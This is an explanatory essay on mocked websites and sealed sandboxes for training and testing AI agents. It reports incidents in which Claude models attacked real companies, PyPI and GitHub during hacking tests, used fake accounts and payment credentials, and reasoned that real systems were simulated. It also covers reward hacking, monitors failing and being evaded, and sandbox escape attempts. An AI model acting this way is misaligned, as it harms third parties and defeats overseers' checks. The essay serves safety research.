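In a shop built this way, code would check Davis's order, mark the return and compute the refund of $54.04. The model would then write the confirmation email. If it wrote "$60" by mistake, the agent would read a wrong figure, but the database would still be right, so a state check would still give the correct result. The mocked shop in τ-bench already works similarly, with code keeping the orders and a model playing the customer.

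The model has to return its text in a fixed format. In a space exploration game, each planet needs a "biome" and a "hazard". In a card game that the team built, the model can invent new cards, but their effects must come from a list that the game's code supports. The format prevents missing fields and unknown effects, but it doesn't ensure that the values make sense. If the model invents a product with a price of $0, the field is valid and the code will charge nothing for the product.

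Feng and colleagues compute a number from a place's coordinates and use it to seed the model's random choices, so a player who returns to a planet should find the same description even though not every place is stored. This depends on the model giving identical output for identical input, which commercial models don't always do. The space game also saves the generated text in files, which would be safer for training. If the model is slow or unavailable, the software uses saved text or a template.

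The method keeps the rules consistent, but the content can still be wrong. The team's travel atlas gives a point near Nairobi a "desert-bloom" theme, which the team describes as correct, although Nairobi is a green city in the highlands. An agent that learned to plan trips in this atlas would pick up false facts about the world along with useful habits. This hardly matters for a task about cancelling a booking, since the checker reads only the part of the world that the code controls.

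## Sealing a copy from the internet, and what happened when one was left open

A mocked shop protects real shops only if the agent can't reach them another way, so a developer has to block every route from the agent's machine to the internet, preferably without the agent noticing. In November 2026, Google described how its Chrome security team does this in Mirror Dimension, a synthetic version of the web for testing Chrome's browsing agent, auto browse.

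### How a real address leads to a generated site

When a browser opens YouTube, it looks up the site's network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names. It then connects and receives a certificate, a signed file that identifies the server. The browser shows a security warning unless the signature traces back to a certificate authority on its list of trusted organisations.

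Suppose a user asks the agent to download the latest episode of a podcast from YouTube. The request contains no web address, so the agent works out for itself that it should go to YouTube's. In Mirror Dimension, the following then happens:

1. The agent's browser, a version of Chrome without a visible window, requests the real YouTube address from inside a sandbox.
2. The sandbox captures the connection before it reaches outside DNS or the public internet and passes it to a proxy, a go-between program on the same system.
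3. The proxy creates a certificate for YouTube on the spot and signs it with an authority that Google invented for the purpose.
4. Chrome accepts the certificate because Google added this authority to the browser's trusted list when the sandbox started.
5. The proxy returns a page from a generated site in place of YouTube.

The agent sees the real address and no warning. On the open internet this would be an attack, and Chrome normally blocks it because an outsider can't add an authority to the trusted list without already controlling the computer. Google controls its own sandbox, so it can add one. It could have avoided certificates by using unencrypted connections, but Chrome would then have labelled the pages "Not Secure".

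Capturing the agent's connections seals the copy from the internet, while the certificate makes the copy convincing. If the proxy made a faulty certificate, the agent would see an error page and no request would leave the machine. If the sandbox failed to capture a request, the agent would reach the real YouTube. Using real addresses makes that failure more serious, because a request for an invented address would usually fail.

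A sealed sandbox may still need one outside connection, because the model often runs on other servers and has to receive each page and send back each action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets rules for outside firms that test its models for hacking skill. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the firm has to keep the access keys outside the sandbox.

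### Building the sites and hiding the test

Google mentions "thousands of simulated websites" and later mentions maintaining hundreds of interactive pages, but it doesn't explain how the two figures relate. The smaller one may count only pages that keep track of what the agent does.

A person describes what a user should be able to do on a site, and three kinds of AI agent build it. A research agent writes the specification, which for a shop might include product filters, a basket that keeps its contents, coupon codes and a multi-step checkout. A builder agent writes the code. Critic agents then open the site in Chrome, click and type, look at screenshots, and check the forms, the error log and the layout on different screen sizes. They report faults to the builder and check its repairs, because a repair sometimes causes a new fault.

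CUA-Gym-Hub also uses agents for planning, building and testing, but Google has another reason to want finished sites. It wants to avoid evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it, which can change what it does. Google found two kinds of clue that cause this:

- **The address.** If Google hosted every copy on one domain of its own, the address bar would show a sandbox's name in front of YouTube's. Google found that telling the agent to visit such an address easily gave the test away.
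- **The site itself.** Agents often notice when a site feels static or half-finished.

Google gives no rates for either, so its account doesn't establish how much Mirror Dimension reduces suspicion.

Google describes a testing system and mentions training only to note that training and testing both require thousands of actions across hundreds of websites. One of the system's main uses is to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions to the agent in a web page. Because Google runs the server, it can put such instructions in the text, in an image or in the labels meant for screen readers, at any step of a task. A developer could probably train agents in the same sandbox, but would also need a reliable checker for every task.

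### Four exercises with the connection left open

Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a piece of secret text, the flag. Developers use these exercises to find out how much harm a model could do as a hacker. Irregular, the firm whose exercises also exposed OpenAI's models to the internet, built all four evaluations involved, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

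The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models could attack, and Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

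| Model | What it reached | What it took the target for | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party's machine, with one person's private information | Part of the exercise | No, it ran until it had used up its token allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company's web application and user records | A real company taking part in the exercise | No, it went on until the server stopped responding |
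| Claude Mythos 5 | PyPI (a public library of Python software), 15 outside systems that installed its malicious package, and a security company's database | A simulated internet | No, time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | One unrelated company's systems, after it had tried several | Targets for other contestants in a simulated internet | Yes, after it recognised a real company's name |

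Opus 4.7 spent most of its session attacking the simulated target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with almost the same name. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user records and deleted an account. The OpenAI exercise with a matching name also ended in a break-in, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Testers could rule out such coincidences by using address endings such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so nobody can register them. But an agent would know from the ending that the site wasn't real.

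The early version of Opus 4.6 probably wouldn't have attacked anyone if it had been able to quit. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run.

Anthropic began searching its records for incidents on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and stopped its hacking evaluations the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs that might have had internet access. Anthropic found that six of these runs, in three incidents, had led to break-ins. It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

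That search relied on AI agents, and it missed some transcripts. Staff found the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and this led them to the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from training. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude read those. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

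This is only limited reassurance because Claude took part in the review. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, also a Claude model, on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did find the Mythos 5 incident, but similar reasoning could have hidden a less obvious case.

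### How Mythos 5 explained away the real internet

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet, and that this was "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, citing the unfamiliar certificate authorities on its connections and the 2026 date on the systems.

Both reasons were understandable but wrong. A copy that intercepts traffic, as Mirror Dimension does, needs an invented certificate authority, so an unfamiliar one can be a sign of a copy, but the authorities that Mythos 5 saw were genuine. A model's training text ends before people use the model, so the true date can look like an invented future one. When security companies' scanners began to install its package, Mythos 5 didn't reconsider and took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

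Anthropic showed other instances of Mythos 5 the results of the model's actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. It had described the results as part of the simulation for 72% and hadn't addressed the question for the rest. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in the long transcript made it interpret it differently.

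To test whether Mythos 5 would have acted differently if it had understood its situation better, Anthropic edited the transcript and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. Mythos 5 dropped its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of the replays.

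Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It answered yes about 88% of the time just after it settled on the plan, about 15% by its 250th action, and almost never when the package went online. Anthropic concludes that the model's commitment to the plan shaped how it interpreted the evidence. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak support for this. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real, but Anthropic warns that the tool can produce false explanations.

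The internal research model tried harder to find out whether it was on the real internet. After the exercise shut down its target, it found that one certificate exactly matched the genuine one. But one reply came back in 0.155 seconds, which it thought too fast for the real internet, and a well-known public file store was missing. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet, set in the future. It reached the same conclusion in 75% of replays.

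In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, its latest, had stopped by itself. The replays make this look like luck. When Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it recognised the company and let it take up to ten more actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake, which was to think it had permission. When Anthropic asked it about the target during the attack, it said that the company was real in 89% of answers and that it had permission in 75%. A record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference to how often it used the site (67% of replays against 69%). A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and the remaining use was mostly reading pages. An instruction from the operator cut it to zero. More realism wouldn't have helped, because Opus 4.7 already knew that the site was real.

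### What Anthropic blames

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and argued that the models had been misled "arguably reasonably". In September it withdrew part of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

Anthropic now blames the four incidents on two faults in the models as well as the open connection. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The second is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still holds that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been sealed as intended. It found no sign that the models pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

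Practice on copies may have contributed. Anthropic found training episodes in which Mythos 5 acted recklessly or dishonestly on a mock website or application and excused it because nothing was real. Faults in these environments had blocked the intended solution, as broken buttons did on many generated sites. The model then tried other approaches, such as guessing large numbers of passwords, making up data or resetting other people's accounts. In one case, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was only in a sandbox.

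About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, or one in 4,000, contained such behaviour, but a training run may include millions of episodes. In these cases, the model was right that the site was a copy. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of its training environments are simulations.

The evidence for this is mixed. In the affected kinds of task, the rate fell from 0.65% early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded the excuse on average. Opus 5, a newer model, had a higher rate late in training (0.21%) than Mythos 5 but behaved better in most of the later tests. Anthropic found no single cause.

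Anthropic found one decision it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on environments designed to teach a model to accept limits. Such an environment might set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse.

Anthropic later returned to a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued with more environments of this kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is good evidence that the extra environments helped, because both models share that checkpoint. However, Anthropic measured the difference in simulated scenarios. It also suspects that reward hacking plays a part, since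 a model it deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments attacked simulated outside systems.

### New rules for prompts and sandboxes

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside firms' hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

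Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them, modified to avoid encouraging models to evade it. If getting caught lowered the reward, training could favour escape attempts that the classifier misses.

Outside firms now have to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should make sure that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a target is offline. Three of the four incidents began after the model lost its target or failed to find the flag.

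Letting a model stop also helps. When Anthropic reran the internal research model with an instruction that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The rules also change how prompts describe the network, replacing "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet." If the first statement is false, a model can use it to infer that any internet it reaches must be fake. The new wording still applies if someone has left a connection open. Prompts also have to list the allowed targets and actions.

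Instructions seem to become less effective as a run goes on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the exercise's limits just before its next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A prompt at the start of a run of ten hours or more may therefore have little effect by the end, so the rules also require a monitor throughout the run.

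### Convincing copies and careless agents

Suppose a developer builds a copy of a bank's website so that an agent can practise making transfers. If the pages contain placeholder text and the address includes the word "sandbox", the agent may suspect a test. It might then be more careful than it would be with a customer's money, because it expects someone to grade it, or less careful, because it thinks no real money is involved. Either way, the developer learns little about how the agent would behave at a real bank.

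Anthropic saw the careless kind of behaviour when it rebuilt the capture-the-flag situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving someone, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had written that its surroundings were fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but thought the people on them were bots or actors.

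These models were right, because the whole scenario was simulated. Anthropic notes that a language model wrote the messages from the supposed people in the scenario, and that the messages may have read that way. A model that acts differently because it notices the simulation might behave better with real people. The true rate of harmful behaviour could therefore be much lower than 31%, although the tests can't show this.

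A more realistic copy would make these results more informative, but it could cause a different problem in training. An agent might make thousands of transfers on copied bank sites with the right addresses, valid certificates and believable customers, and none of its mistakes would hurt anyone. It could learn that it doesn't need to be careful just because a site looks real. When it reached a real bank's site, it would find nothing on the page that it hadn't already seen on the copies. Anthropic defended its models on similar grounds in July, arguing that hacking exercises often include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

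Nobody has directly measured whether more realistic training copies make agents more careless on real sites. Mythos 5's behaviour is consistent with this, but other models that also trained on many simulations behaved better.

A developer can reduce the problem by giving the agent the same limits on the copy as on the real site. In the mock shop, for example, the checker could fail an agent that pays with a colleague's card, even though the card is invented. A state check like the one in *τ-bench* doesn't register what an agent only reads, so the developer would also need to check the agent's actions. An agent trained this way could behave well on a site even if it guessed wrong about whether the site was real.

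### Why newer models behaved better

In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connected during its hacking evaluations and switched off the models' filters. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

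The agent, Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press the project's developer to approve the change. The developer never did, and the agent continued until it reached its token limit. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 forbidden actions on the real internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35, took the other two. Some exercises had faulty instructions that prohibited using the network the intended solution required.

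This time, Mythos 5 didn't dismiss the date. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." The model apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

AISI and Anthropic each published a longer analysis on 23 October. Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. This is worse than Anthropic's September result, in which a plain statement that the host was real stopped the original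 plan to publish the package.

Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer models did much less of this, but they disagree about why. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested.

Both explanations could be true, but two findings support Anthropic's. The version of Mythos 5 trained with more environments that teach limits reasoned with less bias than the released version. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had written that the situation was simulated. If they behaved well mainly because they recognised simulations, they should have been most careful then.

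A model may suspect that nothing it interacts with is real, which would make harmful actions seem to have no consequences, or that someone is grading its conduct, which would make caution seem wise. Anthropic's figures mostly concern the first suspicion, while AISI's doubt concerns the second. A model may also suspect that it is being graded and not write that down.

AISI's doubt applies less to replays of the original incidents, because the first part of each transcript contains real responses from the internet. Anthropic put newer models into three of these transcripts just before the harmful step and let them take one turn. The table shows roughly how often each model declined to proceed.

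| Incident | Model involved | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | 49% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did better than the original model in all three situations, but Opus 5 did no better in one of them. A single turn reveals little about how a model would behave in a run that lasts for hours, and a newer model might find another model's reasoning odd enough to suspect a test.

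METR may be able to add to this. Its agreement with Anthropic gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks, but its review of the incidents was still to come as of 25 October, according to XenoSpectrum. Anthropic has also begun to report on this behaviour when it releases a model. Its safety report for Mythos 5.2 has a section on the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public software libraries, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

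XenoSpectrum reports that AISI has since cut internet access from its capture-the-flag evaluations. This should prevent another attack like the one on GitHub, but future comparisons between models will take place in simulations, where testers will find it harder to tell a careful model from one that has noticed it is being tested.

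## Which rewards for reaching outward a copy removes and which it keeps

Cutting an agent off from the internet protects the people whose systems it might attack, but it doesn't necessarily teach the agent to stop trying. An agent that looks for a way out, finds none and then completes its task by the intended route earns the same reward as one that never looked. Training discourages the attempt only if the attempt lowers the agent's reward.

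### How training changes the chance of an action

PPO, GRPO and many other reinforcement learning algorithms build on one formula, the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here θ is the model's weights and J(θ) is the average reward the model earns with them. The left side is the change to the weights that would raise the average reward fastest. On the right, s is the agent's situation, such as the page on its screen, a is an action it takes there, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses that action. ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the weights that would make that choice more likely. E is the average over the situations the agent meets in training and the actions it takes in them.

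A(s, a) is the advantage of the action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the average reward the agent earns if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the average reward it earns from s over all the actions it might choose, weighted by how often it chooses each. The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), and training makes the action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

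Training reinforces an action only if the agent tries it and it does better than the policy's average. An action the agent never tries adds nothing to the formula, so training neither rewards nor punishes it. But all the agent's actions depend on the same weights, so updating on one action can also change how likely the agent is to take similar actions in other situations.

Trainers have to estimate the advantage from a few attempts. In Weblica's training, for example, the estimate was r − m, an attempt's reward minus the average of its group of four. If the only success in a group came from an outward action, the update reinforces that action even if it usually fails. Over many groups these errors mostly cancel out, but they may not for an action the agent tries only a few times in a run.

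### One outward action in five settings

Suppose an agent has to work out what a supplier will charge for an order. The local method is to read the supplier's price pages and calculate the total, which succeeds 50% of the time. The outward method is to get into another customer's account and look for an old invoice, which succeeds 70% of the time. The agent currently chooses each method half the time, and a success earns a reward of 1.

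On the live web, the agent's average reward is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. The outward method earns 0.7, so its advantage is +0.1 and training makes the method more common. The table shows how this changes on a copy.

| Setting | Reward from outward method | Average reward | Advantage of outward method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Sealed copy, outward method always fails | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
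| Mocked service grants the access | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Sealed copy, agent falls back on the local method for free | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same, but the failed attempt costs 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.49 | −0.01 |

A sealed copy strongly discourages an agent from reaching outward if the attempt ruins the episode. A mocked service that lets the agent into another customer's account encourages reaching outward as much as the live web does, although no real customer is harmed.

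The last two rows are probably closer to most training. An agent that can't get into the account usually has enough steps left to read the price pages. If the detour doesn't lower the reward, the advantage is zero and training leaves the habit in place. A small penalty for each step, like the one in the PPO reward for repaired sites, makes the advantage only slightly negative. A step limit has a similar effect, since an agent that uses steps on a dead end will sometimes run out before it finishes.

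The effect also weakens as the habit becomes rarer. How hard training pushes against an action depends on how often the agent tries it multiplied by the size of its advantage. In the second row, the push is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. When the agent tries the outward method in only 1% of episodes, the advantage is about −0.5, so the push is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 25 times weaker. Training can therefore make an outward action rare fairly quickly but take very long to remove the rest.

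### What sealing takes away

An agent in a sealed copy cannot benefit from anything that exists only outside it, such as real money, rented computing power, help from outsiders and answers posted online. These things can help an agent earn reward only by helping it satisfy the checker, since nothing else gives reward.

Money is one reward that a sealed copy removes. Anthropic found that during the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the model tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency because its plan required a phone number that cost money. In a sealed copy, the same search would have yielded nothing.

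Leaked answers are the most direct help, since they are what the checker accepts. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, tested on BrowseComp with live internet access, had sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked up the answers, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The leaks barely changed the model's score. Anthropic flagged 11 questions that a multi-agent version of Opus 4.6 had solved in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, a difference of three questions out of 1,266. In training, though, those three would have mattered because each would have turned a failure into a full reward. A leaked answer gives the largest advantage on questions an agent can't answer honestly.

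The copy may already contain leaked answers, as the one used by OpenAI's search agent contained BrowseComp's files in September 2026. A developer can search the copy for known benchmark questions and delete the pages that contain them, but the search will miss answers that someone has paraphrased, translated or stored in an unusual format.

Sealing also doesn't cut an agent off from other agents in training. Rogero writes that OpenAI's models exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later with administrator control. OpenAI noticed in early July, when the system crashed. It revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Rogero says the continued training reinforced this behaviour, which is likely if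 the messages helped the agents earn reward, but he doesn't show that they did.

### What an agent can still gain inside a copy

A useful copy of a shop needs customers with accounts, and a useful copy of an office system needs staff with different permissions. If an agent can finish its task faster by using someone else's account or giving itself more access, the reward for doing so exists in the copy just as it does on the live web. A state check wouldn't detect an agent that only read another customer's records.

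Some of these gains come from errors in the copy. In the training episodes where Mythos 5 reset other people's accounts on mock websites, flaws had made the intended solution unavailable. The local method never succeeded there, so any outward action that sometimes worked had a positive advantage. A broken button can therefore waste computing time and, if the copy contains an account the agent isn't supposed to use, also lead training to reinforce using that account.

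An agent can also earn reward by exploiting whatever its checker reads. If it can open the stored answer, the test files or the grading rules, reading them may be easier than doing the task, and if it can edit them, it may not have to do the task at all. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 331 command-line environments, taken from popular public benchmarks, that let an agent earn reward without doing what the designer intended. It includes 3,632 recorded exploits by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The collection contains only environments with a known weakness, so it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, but all 331 were in use as tests.

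Strong models look for these openings. According to Rogero, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a coding test, including by trying to obtain the grading rules. He also describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. When human instructions conflicted with what the grader would reward, o3 favoured the grader, increasingly so as training went on.

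Most of this behaviour is less dramatic than breaking into an account. Anthropic used a classifier to look for episodes in Mythos 5's training in which the model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged 3.4% of episodes early in training and about 2% later. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check the rule. In another 15.5%, it guessed what the answer key probably said, even when it had worked out a different answer. In only 0.5% did it use the excuse that nothing was real. So in Anthropic's data, the model's reasoning around rules involved the checker much more often than the idea of being in a simulation, and every copy has a checker, whether or not it is sealed.

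### When the seal has a gap

The example so far assumes that a sealed copy never leaks. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview (an earlier model than Mythos 5), the model tried to get past network restrictions in about 0.05% of its training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%, or about one attempt in five. When it succeeded, it downloaded data from the internet that gave it a shortcut.

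In the example, suppose the agent tries the outward method and falls back on the local one if it fails, at a cost of 0.02 for the attempt. If the seal leaks with probability q, the outward method earns:

0.7 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) − 0.02

This equals the local method's 0.5 when q is 0.1. If more than one attempt in ten gets through, the outward method has a positive advantage again. At one in five it earns 0.52, and training slowly makes it more common. The real rewards and penalties for Mythos Preview could be quite different, and a developer who notices the gap will close it. But the example shows that when failed attempts lose little reward, training can favor reaching outward even if only a small share of attempts succeed.

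Blocking one way to reach outside the training environment doesn't remove an agent's reason to look for another. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some ways of using GitHub during training, agents tried to get around the block with other commands, Rogero writes. Training discourages the blocked commands because they have become useless, but it hasn't yet discouraged whatever the agent tries instead.

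### Why a penalty can fail on harder tasks

A developer who can't make an outward action impossible can subtract something from the reward when a monitor detects one. Watanabe argues that such a penalty always has a price at which it is worth paying. The training then maximises:

average reward − λ × average number of violations

where λ is the size of the penalty. Watanabe (2026), in *The Off-Support Barrier*, describes a rule that a developer enforces in this way as "for sale" for any finite λ.

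If λ is 0.5 and the monitor catches half of the outward attempts, the outward method in the example earns 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45, slightly less than the local method's 0.5, so training discourages it. On a harder task, where the local method succeeds only 10% of the time but an old invoice is as easy to find as before, the outward method still earns 0.45 and the local method earns 0.1, so training favours the outward method despite the penalty. This fits Rogero's report of a finding by a researcher named Thaman that some models which don't reward hack on standard tasks start again on harder versions. It may also help explain why the September agent reached outward although OpenAI's reward already penalised that, since BrowseComp's questions are very hard.

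A much larger penalty can discourage honest attempts, because monitors make mistakes. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest attempts and the penalty is 50, an honest attempt loses 1 on average but earns only 0.5, so the agent would do better by not trying.

A penalty can also teach a model to evade the monitor, which Anthropic tried to avoid with its training classifier. Rogero cites OpenAI research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intentions while still cheating.

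Watanabe gives a second formula, for training that pulls the model back towards its starting point as it learns. Developers often use this kind of training to keep a model from changing too much. If training ran to its optimum, the probability of each possible episode τ would be proportional to:

π_ref(τ) × exp(R(τ) / β)

Here π_ref(τ) is the probability that the starting model would produce episode τ, R(τ) is the episode's reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. Training multiplies the probability of every successful episode by the same factor, whether or not the success was honest. So successes from reaching outward and honest successes both become more common, and the ratio between them stays the same as in the starting model.

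If the starting model solves a hard task honestly in 1% of episodes and by an outward route in 3%, and β is 0.2, a success becomes about 148 times more likely relative to a failure. The table shows the share of each kind of episode at the optimum.

| Kind of episode | Starting model | Trained, outward route open | Trained, outward route sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1% | 21.5% | 60.0% |
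| Outward attempt | 3% | 64.6% | 1.2% |
| Other failure | 96% | 13.9% | 38.8% |

When the outward route is open, the model ends up reaching outward in most episodes, although it rarely did so at first. Sealing the route almost triples honest success and cuts outward attempts to about one episode in 80. Some attempts remain because the formula rules out an episode completely only if the starting model would never have produced it.

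### Training on 80 exploitable environments

Anthropic ran an experiment on what a model learns when reward hacking succeeds. It deliberately trained a large model, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8, on 80 of its own training environments that had a known weakness. In some, Anthropic's monitoring had caught a model reward hacking during a real training run. Reviewers had found the others exploitable during quality checks.

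To get a high score, the resulting model tampered with its reward function, repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task, and gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward it. Anthropic also placed it in simulations that borrowed elements from the attack on Hugging Face and from AISI's tests. There it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, including those of the simulated company and of simulated outsiders. Another language model wrote the results of every action, so the trained model never acted on a real system.

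Anthropic ran the same simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much. In a later test based on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, the model could complete the task only by going through systems outside the exercise, and under the prompt's rules, using an unrelated weakness didn't count. Anthropic kept the steps easy so the test would measure willingness more than skill. The variant attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error about 26% to 52%), while eight production models, including the standard Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, never did.

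The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is the strongest part of the design. The two versions differ only in the extra training, so something in that training made the model more willing to attack. Because the simulations looked different from the training tasks, the result also shows that a habit of exploiting checkers can spread to actions the checkers never rewarded. This can undermine the isolation of a copy, since the same weights produce the agent's behavior on every task. An agent may learn from a weak checker inside a copy that doing whatever it takes earns reward, and then try to break out of the copy.

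Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the experiment's 80 environments had internet access. If none did, the model learned to attack outside systems without ever gaining anything from them, and sealing the environments would not be enough on its own to prevent this. If some did, part of the behaviour might come from rewards that sealing would have removed.

It also has no comparison model trained for the same time on repaired versions of the same tasks, so some of the change could come from more practice at long and difficult tasks. That practice probably explains only a small part of the effect, because the production models have also had a lot of reinforcement learning, mostly on sounder environments, and scored zero.

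All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas a production run mixes weak environments with many sound ones. When Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. A model that trains in a weak environment only occasionally may learn a milder version of the habit, or none. Anthropic says cheating in training isn't the only cause of misbehaviour, either in general or in its own four incidents.

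Finally, the tests were simulations, and if the model noticed this, the 38% might have been lower against a real company. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an earlier Anthropic study of reward hacking, made without the details of Anthropic's environments or access to Claude's weights.

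### Can a designer make overreach unprofitable?

The case for yes is that the developer owns everything in a copy. The trainer can record every request, mark some accounts as off limits and fail any episode that touches them, whereas on the live web a trainer can't tell whether an agent has read another customer's invoice. In the supplier example, failing those episodes changes the outward method's advantage from +0.1 to −0.25, even if the mocked service still grants the access. This costs nothing extra per episode and harms nobody, so a developer can repeat it on thousands of tasks.

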